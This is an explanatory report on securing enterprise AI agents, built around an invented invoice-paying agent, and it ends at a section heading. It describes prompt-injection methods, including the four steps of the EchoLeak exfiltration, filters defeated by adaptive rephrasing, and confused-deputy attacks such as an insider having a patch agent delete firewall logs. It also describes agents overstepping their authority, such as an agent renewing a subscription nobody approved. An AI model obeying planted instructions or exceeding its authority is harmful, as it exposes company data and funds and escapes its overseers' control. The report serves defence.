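# Securing and monitoring AI agents and AI-built software in the enterprise

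## Why autonomous software needs different security

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, using software tools, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test code, and process paperwork such as invoices. Agents need access to company data and systems to do this work, which they get much as employees do, by presenting a password, key or similar secret. Many companies also run AI-built applications, meaning software whose code an AI model largely wrote, sometimes for people who do not read code.

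Companies protect their systems and data with methods developed for employees and conventional programs. Employees use judgment, work at human speed and answer to a manager. Conventional programs work fast but follow steps that a developer wrote in advance. An agent works at the speed of a program and has some of an employee's discretion. Through 2026, security teams, software vendors and governments have argued over how much of existing security practice still works for agents.

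### The parts of an agent

The core of an AI agent is a model, nearly always a large language model, which is a program trained on huge quantities of text to take in text and produce text. A model cannot open a file or pay a bill on its own. It acts only through the harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out the actions it requests. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts operational settings, as well as code, as part of the harness, so two companies that run the same model in the same product can still have quite different agents.

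A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or making a payment. Many agents connect to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An agent's memory includes the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, which holds the instructions, the task and the results so far. The harness may also save notes to storage and bring them back in a later task.

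A credential is a secret that proves identity or permission to a system. A token is a credential that a system issues for limited use and that usually expires. When an account or credential belongs to software rather than a person, security teams call it a non-human identity. They try to apply the rule of least privilege to these identities as well as to staff, giving each user or program only the access its task needs.

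Where an agent runs matters a good deal for its security. A harness on an employee's laptop can often reach whatever the laptop can reach, while a harness on a provider's servers leaves part of the protection to the provider. *Trustworthy agents*, an April 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats this environment as a layer of the agent, alongside the model, harness and tools. It warns that a careless setting in the harness, tools or environment can undo the model's good training.

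### One invoice from request to payment

An invented company will serve as the example. It receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and has an agent to handle them. The agent's task is to check each invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, pay the ones that match, and pass the rest to the accounts staff. It can read the invoice mailbox, search purchase orders, look up suppliers, make payments and message a colleague, and it holds a credential for each of these systems. A routine invoice goes like this:

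1. An invoice for packaging arrives. The harness starts a task and assembles a block of text: the standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the invoice itself.
2. The model takes in the text and produces a request to search for the purchase order number printed on the invoice.
3. The harness runs the search, presenting the agent's credential to the purchasing database, and adds the result to the text.
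4. The model takes in the longer text and requests the supplier's record, so as to compare bank details. The harness fetches it.
5. Everything matches, and the model requests a payment. The harness passes the request to the payment system, which checks the credential and the amount and pays.
6. The model produces a closing note in place of a further request, and the harness files it and ends the task.

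InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes this loop as common to all AI agents. The invoice above took three tool calls, but an agent could make hundreds before it replies to its user, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also highlights the repetition, since each pass can give the model new data and tools.

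In this loop, the model's output is only a request until other software acts on it, so a check can be placed there that does not depend on the model working correctly. The loop also puts the invoice, which an outsider wrote, in the same block of text as the company's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the invoice, an attack known as prompt injection.

### An unexpected renewal

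An agent can cause trouble even when nobody attacks it. OpenAI, which sells agents itself, gives a good example in *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security. Suppose an invoice agent finds a notice that the company's document-signing subscription, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse.

An accounts employee faced with a subscription renewal would recognise it as a new commitment and take it to someone who can approve it. A conventional payment program would stop, because a renewal falls outside its rules. An AI agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps it do its job, and attempt the payment. The supplier may well be an approved one and the amount within the limit, so the payment system would let the payment through. The company would then have entered into a contract that nobody with the authority to make contracts had approved.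 OpenAI says that a credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

The employee in this comparison is somewhat idealised. Real clerks renew things without asking, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often agents overstep compared with people. But the comparison with the conventional program doesn't depend on figures. The program can do only what is on its list of permitted actions, whereas the agent has a goal and a set of tools and can still take actions that its instructions fail to mention.

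Telling the agent never to renew a subscription would probably prevent this renewal, but not other unwanted commitments. Next month the agent might accept a supplier's revised payment terms to settle a dispute, or buy more storage because the invoice archive is full. The agent is useful because it handles cases nobody listed, so even a longer list of prohibitions will leave gaps. OpenAI's own answer is to limit the agent's authority to the task and to require approval from outside the agent for any new commitment.

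### What the usual controls take for granted

Large companies already own a good many security controls, and each of them embodies some picture of who is acting.

| Control | What it does | Who its designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Filters traffic between networks | An outsider trying to get in, or an internal machine contacting a forbidden address |
| Access management | Confirms an identity, then allows or refuses its requests | A known person or program whose needs someone can settle in advance |
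| Data-loss prevention | Scans outgoing messages and files for sensitive content | Someone moving recognisable data out of the company |
| Endpoint protection | Watches laptops and servers for hostile software and behaviour | Malware, or an intruder at someone else's machine |
| Log analysis | Searches records of activity for signs of an attack | A person or program with stable habits, slow enough for an analyst to catch up |

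None of the five catches the renewal. The traffic goes to a payment system the agent uses every day, the credential is valid, no confidential file leaves the company, the harness is approved software, and the log shows a payment to a familiar supplier.

The first reason is that an agent always has valid credentials, so controls that look for unauthorised access are of little use against it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because everything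 happens under the trusted agent's identity, so the company notices late. Records are even less clear when an agent runs under an employee's own account, because the log shows the employee doing whatever the agent did. Two NIST identity specialists criticise this arrangement, which is common on laptops, in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on NIST's blog.

An agent also chooses its actions at run time, which undermines access management in particular. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, so an administrator has to know what the task needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

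Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorisation software evaluates one request at a time, checking whether a user may perform a given action on a given record. It usually has no information about the plan the request belongs to or what the same user did a minute ago. Suppose the invoice agent also had permission to update suppliers' bank details. Updating an account number is permitted, and so is paying the supplier, but the two together are a classic fraud. Tallam adds that such software recognises only a single requester, although an agent's authority may have passed from a person to a planning agent to a second agent that does the work. The software has no natural way to give the second agent less power than the first. It also can only allow or refuse a request, when it might be better to reduce the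 amount or ask a human.

These gaps are real, though Tallam's claim that the existing stack "does not extend" is too strong. Companies have long barred any one clerk from both changing bank details and releasing payments, and they can apply that rule to an agent today. Tallam's design also keeps existing authorisation software for the decisions it handles well and adds new logic around it.

Agents can also be short-lived. The harness may start a new copy for each invoice and shut it down once the invoice is paid, and some agents create sub-agents for part of a task. Account management is designed around employees, who join, have their access reviewed occasionally and eventually leave. An agent that runs for forty seconds doesn't fit this process, and log analysis has no record of its past behaviour to compare against. The NIST specialists observe that many companies deploy short-lived agents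 without realising that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

The last difference is speed. At three tool calls per invoice, even the modest agent in our example makes 30,000 calls a month. A person reviewing every call would have about 21 seconds for each, working eight hours a day, 22 days a month, without breaks. The six agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, so that malicious behaviour or errors go unnoticed.

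Of these four properties, only the choice of actions at run time is new. Ordinary software has held valid credentials for decades, cloud computing jobs start and finish within seconds, and payment networks run without a human watching each transaction. Organisations could tolerate this because a developer had decided in advance what the software would do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the same point in comments to NIST in March 2026, saying that organisations need to trust only the execution of ordinary software but must also trust an agent's judgment. When software chooses its own actions at run time, the other three properties become dangerous in a way they were not before.

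### A new discipline or an extension of the old one

In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked the public about the security risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside an agent. It set aside risks that agents share with all software, such as flaws in a login mechanism. The risks it named were hostile data that misleads or corrupts the model, backdoors planted in the model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The subscription renewal is an example of the last. NIST also asked whether any established security practices might not suit agents.

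*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), which NIST published in May as AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents agreed just as widely that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, found the same two views. Commenters treated agents as categorically different from both conventional software and chatbots, but their most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks rather than build a parallel one.

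The six agencies agree that organisations should handle AI security within their established frameworks rather than as a standalone discipline, because AI systems are IT systems that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also built on existing frameworks while identifying some new considerations.

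The best support for this view comes from the mistakes companies are making. According to the NIST specialists, people give agents their own passwords, issue keys that never expire, leave those keys in readable configuration files, and grant broad access because narrow access takes longer to set up. Security teams have fought all of these habits for decades, and standards already exist to deal with much of the problem. A company with these habits will gain little from an agent-security product until it fixes them.

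Still, the agencies acknowledge in the same guidance that security tooling for agents has gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying 10,000 invoices a month is hard to describe that way. Existing frameworks will look more adequate when organisations keep agents away from work that would strain those frameworks, but many companies will not limit agents that way.

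The firms that sell new security products make the loudest case for them. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, a Cisco vice-president says that companies interview new employees and check their backgrounds but do nothing similar for agents: "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes." The article adds that many enterprises now plan for a non-human population several times the size of their human one. It lists four capabilities that it says older access management never had to provide: discovering the agents already running, issuing them cryptographic credentials tied to hardware, authorising individual actions, and keeping a continuous record. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), which summarises coverage of a conference held by the identity-management company SailPoint,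 relays a similar message from SailPoint's chief executive. He argues that traditional administration cannot cope and that companies need decisions in real time.

CNAS, which has no such product to sell, also thinks that the field lacks mature frameworks for trusting an agent's judgment. Still, the commercial interest behind the list is a reason to check it item by item. Cryptographic identities for software, for instance, already exist. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework that issues them to running programs, among the existing standards. Authorising each action according to the task behind it is much closer to a real gap, but the evidence that new designs fill it is still limited. Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, built a prototype of the decision-making core that returns an answer in a few millionths of a second, but has yet to evaluate the full system against a live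 agent benchmark.

The advocates of existing frameworks also have a stake in the outcome. Amazon and Microsoft both asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that a standard favours firms whose products already match it. They worry most about agent identity, where several commenters promoted their own designs as the foundation and the firm whose design is chosen could gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic warned in its comments that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. That concern is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests as a developer of agents. Docusign, which sells document-signing subscriptions, illustrated the need for human checkpoints with the example of an agent that commits its company to a $1 million renewal.

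Most of the parties therefore agree on the principles but disagree about how much new technology is needed to apply them. The company with the invoice agent can start with the cheapest fix. Its payment system can probably already require a second approval for any payment that lacks a matching purchase order, and that setting alone would have stopped the renewal. But the payment system cannot identify which task a request belongs to when hundreds of tasks share one credential. A product that is claimed to solve that problem may be worth buying, and the company can reasonably ask the seller to show it blocking the renewal and paying the packaging invoice.

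## Finding the agents in use and deciding which may run

The company that set up the invoice agent knows about it, but probably has other agents it doesn't know about. Employees come through a hiring process and most business programs come through the IT department, so there is a record of them from the start. But an agent can start as a short script and a key to a model provider's service, and nobody has to register either. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) warns that controls limited to registered agents cover "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one," and concludes that a company has to discover its agents because it cannot count on having set them up.

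### How common unknown agents are

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The survey also found that 68% were highly confident in their visibility of their agents. These findings can be consistent, though the Alliance treats them as a contradiction. A company that searches properly will find unknown agents and may be confident because it searches. Some of the 18% that found nothing may not have looked. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

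An earlier survey, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), drew 445 responses in September and November 2025. Zenity, another agent-security vendor, paid for it. Of the organisations, 43% said more than half of their employees regularly use agents, and 54% reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a much larger group of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom say their AI can act on its own.

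Figures on incidents are harder to use. The survey for Token Security found that 65% of organisations had an agent-related incident within a year, while the one for Zenity found 47%. Part of the gap may come from the definition of an incident. According to Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the higher figure covers "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include automation with no model. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that the research firm EMA also arrived at 65%, but for enterprises whose agents went beyond their intended scope. The unexpected subscription renewal would count there even if the company was happy with it.

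Later reporting has also inflated the figures. The Alliance reported data exposure at 61% and financial loss at 35%, and said that no respondent had escaped material impact. Since about a third of the sample had no incident, these must be percentages of the affected organisations, which puts data exposure at roughly 40% of the whole sample. By August, Token Security (2026) was writing that six in ten enterprises were experiencing data exposure.

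Few figures come from outside the industry. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI of any kind, and only 24% of those had security measures for it. The survey includes many very small firms, so it isn't a good guide to large companies. Unknown agents are common among organisations whose security staff answer vendors' surveys, but a company will learn more from counting its own agents.

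### Where to look

Permission records are a good place to start, because they lead to agents that can already reach company systems or data. When an employee approves an outside service's access to the company mailbox, the identity system records a permission grant, usually called an OAuth grant, that lists the service, the employee and the access. Administrators can also list the accounts, keys and cloud roles they have issued to software. But a grant doesn't show whether the service is an agent or a calendar plug-in. An agent that works inside an employee's logged-in session leaves a record only of the employee's own sign-in, and some systems issue keys that the central identity system never records.

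Network logs show which machines connect to AI services, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes several gaps in them. A log shows the connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same model provider. Laptops spend much of their time away from the office network, where its logs don't record their connections. A model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Discovery products also rely on catalogues of applications. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000, but its product cannot discover an application that isn't listed.

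An ordinary software inventory of laptops and servers will find an installed coding agent, but it can miss a home-made agent of a few dozen lines, which has no installer. Behaviour alone is also an unreliable sign, because a lot of ordinary developer software keeps a connection open and runs commands, just as agents do. Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, running each five times. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same program as an agent but connected it to a service that isn't AI. Two rules that considered only behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the program is connecting to a known AI service, flagged no twins and caught every agent in most runs.

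The test is too small to rank products, but it gives a good idea of what scanning misses. The detector caught an intermittent agent in about one scan in three. With hourly scans, an agent that works on and off all day would probably be detected by evening, but one that runs for forty seconds a day has about a 1% chance of being active during one of them. Agents inside virtual machines or on a provider's servers don't appear at all. A clerk's home-made copy of the invoice agent would also be hard to detect. It could make payments over the network without running a command on the laptop, so its connection to the model might be the only clue.

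Searching code repositories can reveal agents before they go live. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses source code to identify the tools and other components an agent program depends on. The same search can start a list of AI-written applications, which need their own checks. A repository search will miss scripts that nobody saved there and agents that employees assembled in a visual builder, and it will turn up many abandoned experiments.

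The hardest agents to find may be in software the company already bought. A supplier adds an agent to its accounting or customer-service product, and the agent runs on the supplier's servers under access the company granted years ago. Laptop scans and repository searches can't find it, and the network traffic goes to a familiar address. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar article by an executive at a security vendor, cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. Even if the forecast is well off, somebody needs to read release notes, check each product's administration settings and ask suppliers.

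Every source has gaps, so it is useful to compare them. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for disagreements between code, running deployments and issued credentials. Code for an agent that never went live is mostly harmless, but a working credential that appears in no code needs an explanation. Suppose the payment system lists two software accounts that can release payments, but the company knows of only one invoice agent. The second account might belong to a forgotten pilot, which someone can check with a phone call. Oswal and Cadeddu sell governance software for agents, though they admit that their own agent scanner is a tested library that nothing runs yet.

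The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend a similar comparison of running agents against a registry of approved ones, and would deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. Canale and Soulis prefer to inform employees without blocking, because blocking tends to push use somewhere less visible. Both approaches can be right, since a payment system should refuse an unregistered key, while an employee with an unapproved writing assistant may only need a notice and an approved alternative.

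### What to record

OpenAI advises keeping an inventory of pilot agents as well as production ones, with the owner, purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions of each. An entry for the invoice agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Check supplier invoices and pay those that match a purchase order |
| Model and harness | Provider, model version, harness version and where it runs |
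| Tools | Mailbox, purchase-order search, supplier lookup, payments, staff messages |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders, suppliers' bank details |
| Credentials | One for each of the five systems, with issuer and expiry date |
| Possible actions | Pay any supplier on file up to the payment limit; message any colleague |
| End | Next review date, and who removes its access when it retires |

The possible actions should include everything the agent's credentials permit, even where its purpose is narrower. For instance, this agent's credentials permit the document-signing renewal, although that is outside its purpose.

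The fields companies most often lack are an agent's owner and end date. In the survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the survey for Token Security, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, an agent that nobody uses may still hold a working key to the payment system.

Some entries need a more detailed attachment, called an agent bill of materials. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that a company can find every program containing a faulty one. The agent version also lists things outside the code that shape the agent's behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes including the model and its training data, the standing instructions, the starting memory, and any MCP servers, which can feed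 the agent new instructions while it runs. Its sample entry for an MCP server gives a name, version, permissions, signature, date of last security review and hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The survey describes the concept but offers no working tool.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that a list of an agent's parts leaves out what the agent is allowed to do. Its format records the agent's autonomy, the permissions of each tool, the scope of its credentials, the approvals it needs and the logs it keeps, and refers to existing bills of materials for the parts. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval. Their software caught all 33. This was an easy test, since the software only had to compare two versions of a form, and it would not catch a permission that nobody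 had recorded. But the form is still a simple way to notice that an agent that was read-only last month now has write access. A company that asks a supplier for an agent bill of materials should specify that it wants both the parts and the permissions, because the term can mean either.

### Ranking three agents

OpenAI suggests three measures for deciding which agents to review first when a company finds too many to review at once. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The blast radius is the harm the agent could still do if all enforced controls worked. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't reduce the blast radius, because nothing enforces that instruction. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something independent has to make another decision.

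Suppose the company has two more agents. One drafts replies to customers, which staff must send themselves. The other administers servers, with full administrator rights and no need for approvals. The payment system lets the invoice agent pay up to $5,000 per invoice, only to accounts on file, with no daily limit.

| Agent | Reachable surface | Blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
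| Server administration | Every server, and any keys stored on them | Outages, data theft, deleted data and deleted logs | Wiping the servers and any backups they can reach |
| Invoices | Five finance and messaging systems | Wrong payments to suppliers on file, and misleading messages to staff | About $2.3 million in payments in one day |
| Customer replies | All customer records | Leaks by any route other than the reply itself | A bad draft, if it has no other way out |

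The server agent comes first because its worst effect is the largest and the hardest to reverse. In the six agencies' example, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. The company then loses the evidence along with the data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, also advises counting keys, permission grants and logged-in sessions as part of the blast radius, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A server can hold keys to many other systems.

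The invoice agent would pay out about $2.3 million in a day if each of its roughly 455 payments reached the $5,000 limit, which applies to individual payments and not to their total. A daily limit of $100,000 would cut that maximum by more than 95%, although it would also delay some legitimate invoices. Much of the money would go to genuine suppliers, so the company might recover some of it.

The reply agent's position depends on whether it can also search the web. If it can, it could put a customer's details into a search query, and no one could recall them afterwards. OpenAI uses a similar agent to show that approving the outgoing message doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or stop them from leaving by another permitted path. A reply agent with web search might well belong above the invoice agent.

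Companies with many agents may want to score them instead of discussing each one. Dutta and Moharir calculated a score from autonomy, tools, data, exposure, memory and weak governance, and checked it against a second formula. The two formulas ranked the agents in broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. Companies can use the score to decide which agents to review first, but a "moderate" label is a poor reason to let an agent run.

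### Low-risk tasks only, or more as evidence grows

Read literally, the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out all three agents. Even the one that only writes drafts is ruled out, because it reads customer records. OpenAI recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and limited access, then considering wider access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. OpenAI's advice leaves it room to sell more agents, while the agencies don't pay for the staff time needed to process 10,000 invoices without an agent.

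The two positions overlap. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy step by step and loses them after failures. They base their caution on the current state of security practices, testing methods and standards. The main difference is that the agencies judge the risk of the task itself, while OpenAI judges the harm that remains once controls are in place. For example, paying invoices is not a low-risk task, but little risk may remain if the agent can pay only invoices under $200 from long-standing suppliers, up to a small daily total.

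That reasoning is sound only if the controls work. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the NCSC issued interim advice warning that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. The advice recommends isolation, restricted network access and human oversight for higher-risk deployments. So one of the six agencies is already helping organisations go beyond low-risk tasks, or at least accepts that they will. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes a more practical test the NCSC set in May, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

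Most companies have already passed the agencies' limit, and an absolute rule that most ignore won't protect them much. In the survey for Token Security, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk actions, and another 13% ran agents fully autonomously. *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, according to the data-protection vendor Veeam, 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa admit that automated AI workflows touch sensitive data without full oversight.

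But common practice isn't evidence of safety, and many of these companies would also struggle to meet OpenAI's condition, because a company that can't see what an agent does has no evidence to justify widening the agent's access. In the survey for Zenity, 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and only 16% were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* cites a briefing in which 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents may do, which tools they use or what data they access.

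Phased deployment is better, provided that each step depends on evidence rather than a schedule. The invoice agent could begin by recommending payments for clerks to make. If the clerks check 3,000 typical recommendations and find no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. At 10,000 invoices a month, that could still mean up to ten wrong payments a month, which is probably tolerable at $200 each but not at $5,000. The sample provides very little evidence about fraud, since an attacker will design an invoice to be unlike the ones the clerks checked. The company therefore needs to test the agent against hostile invoices before letting it pay anything.

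The reply agent can start sooner, once the company removes its web search and limits it to the customer whose case is open. The server agent should begin by reading logs and proposing commands for an engineer to run. If it does this well, the company may later let it restart a service by itself. Deleting backups is hard to reverse and rarely urgent, so the company may never have a good reason to let the agent do it alone.

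## Working out how an agent can be misled or go wrong

Before a company tests its invoice agent against hostile invoices, it has to decide what a hostile invoice could achieve. This is called threat modelling. Security teams list the ways a system could cause harm and check what would stop each one before anyone attacks it. For an agent, OpenAI recommends tracing each path from untrusted content to an action that matters, then naming the independent barrier on that path.

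### Tracing the paths

A barrier is independent if it would hold even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. A payment system that refuses unknown accounts is independent, but a rule in the agent's standing instructions is not, because a fooled model can ignore it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption is pessimistic, but it means the team doesn't have to estimate how likely a malicious invoice is to fool the model.

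For the invoice agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Source of the content | What the agent might do | Independent barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice from a stranger | Pay the stranger's account | The payment system pays only accounts on file |
| Invoice from a supplier on file | Pay for goods nobody ordered | Second approval for payments without a purchase order, if the company has switched it on |
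| Invoice from a stranger | Message a clerk, asking for a change to a supplier's bank details | None in the software |
| New tool description from an MCP server | Send supplier data to the wrong service | Review of tool changes, if the company does any |

The message to the clerk is the most worrying path. A clerk will probably trust the company's own agent, and once the clerk has changed the account number, the agent will pay the supplier's next genuine invoice to the thief. The payment system would allow this because the new account would be on file. The best barrier is a phone call to the supplier, on a number the company already had, to confirm the change.

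Tool descriptions can also mislead an agent because they are part of the text the model processes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which a dishonest tool provider could exploit.

OpenAI describes a similar path for a coding agent. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private code repository, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent should have permission to propose a fix but not to put one into production. The agent may still waste time on a bad proposal, but the threat model is used to assess whether that proposal can take effect.

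### Why a model takes orders from an invoice

Conventional software is safe largely because it keeps instructions apart from data. If a website pastes a visitor's name directly into a database command, a visitor can type a command into the name box and the database will run it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to NIST from the AI company Perplexity, describes language models as the latest and perhaps most severe case of the old problem of mixing instructions with data.

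A language model has no such separation, because the invoice sits in the same block of text as the company's instructions. The harness can put labels around the invoice, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will respect the labels. If the invoice is worded unusually enough, the model may treat part of it as an instruction. Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks whose instructions arrive in content the agent reads during its work.

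Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an invoice wouldn't work either. Invoices contain many legitimate requests, such as to pay by a certain date or quote a reference number, and the agent has to act on some of them. Whether a request is legitimate depends on what the company wants, which the agent can't learn from the invoice.

Companies can still make attacks less likely to succeed by adding a warning to the model's instructions or by putting a filter in front of the model to look for planted commands. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI developer Reflection tried a warning. Reflection added a short policy to the harness stating that tool outputs are data and that only the user's request shows what the user wants. With the policy, the success rate of one attack against Reflection's Beam model fell from 3.1% of episodes to 0.3%, and the agent completed about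 as many of its ordinary tasks as before.

That is a good result for a few lines of text, but Reflection used the same planted message template throughout. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different harnesses, so its result doesn't show how well the policy works. It does suggest that a low success rate for one fixed attack is weak evidence of safety.

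Warnings are also less effective against subtler attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the task the agent is already doing instead of ordering it to do something else. One defence it tests is spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart. Spotlighting cut the attacks' success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Kimi K2.5, the rate was 17.4% without spotlighting and 17.5% with it.

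Filters have a similar weakness. An attacker can keep rephrasing the same request, and the filter has to recognise every version without stopping honest mail. Our company can't simply make the filter stricter, because wrongly stopping 1% of genuine invoices would leave 100 suppliers a month asking where their money was. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers adapted their wording to twelve published defences and raised their success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

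### Private data, outside text and a way out

Prompt injection is most dangerous for confidentiality when an agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If an agent lacks any one of the three, an outsider can't steal data through it, even if its model follows every injected instruction.

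In practice, the way for data to get out is the hardest of the three to spot. A web search is one, as with the agent that drafts customer replies. The invoice agent can't email outsiders, but each payment may carry a short reference that the recipient reads. A dishonest supplier on file could perhaps get a competitor's bank details that way. The company can prevent this by having the payment system, rather than the agent, write the reference.

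EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, had all three parts. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. The data flowed as follows:

1. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't need to open it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot's search returned the attacker's email along with confidential material, and the model received both together.
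3. The model followed the email's instructions and placed some of the confidential material inside the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. The request carried the data through a trusted Microsoft service to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions and restrictions on outside links and images, but the researchers found a way past each of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the public announcement in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It said that no customer had been affected. In a similar assistant, step 4 is the best place for a barrier. If the software does not load images from addresses that the model wrote, the data stays inside even when the model follows the instructions in the email.

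The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent that can't send data out can still pay a false invoice or delete a file, and the older idea of a "confused deputy" is more useful for those cases. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy used the term for a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file kept there, and it overwrote the company's billing records, which the user had no right to change.

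In EchoLeak, Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's access on behalf of the sender of an email. This can happen without hidden text. The patching agent was also a confused deputy when it cleared the firewall logs for an insider who had simply asked. A clerk who isn't allowed to release payments could try the same with the invoice agent by replying to one of its messages and telling it to pay a disputed bill. Li and colleagues add that an attacker who manipulates a low-privilege agent may get it to instruct a more powerful one, which then does something that neither the user nor the first agent intended.

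### What attackers achieve in tests

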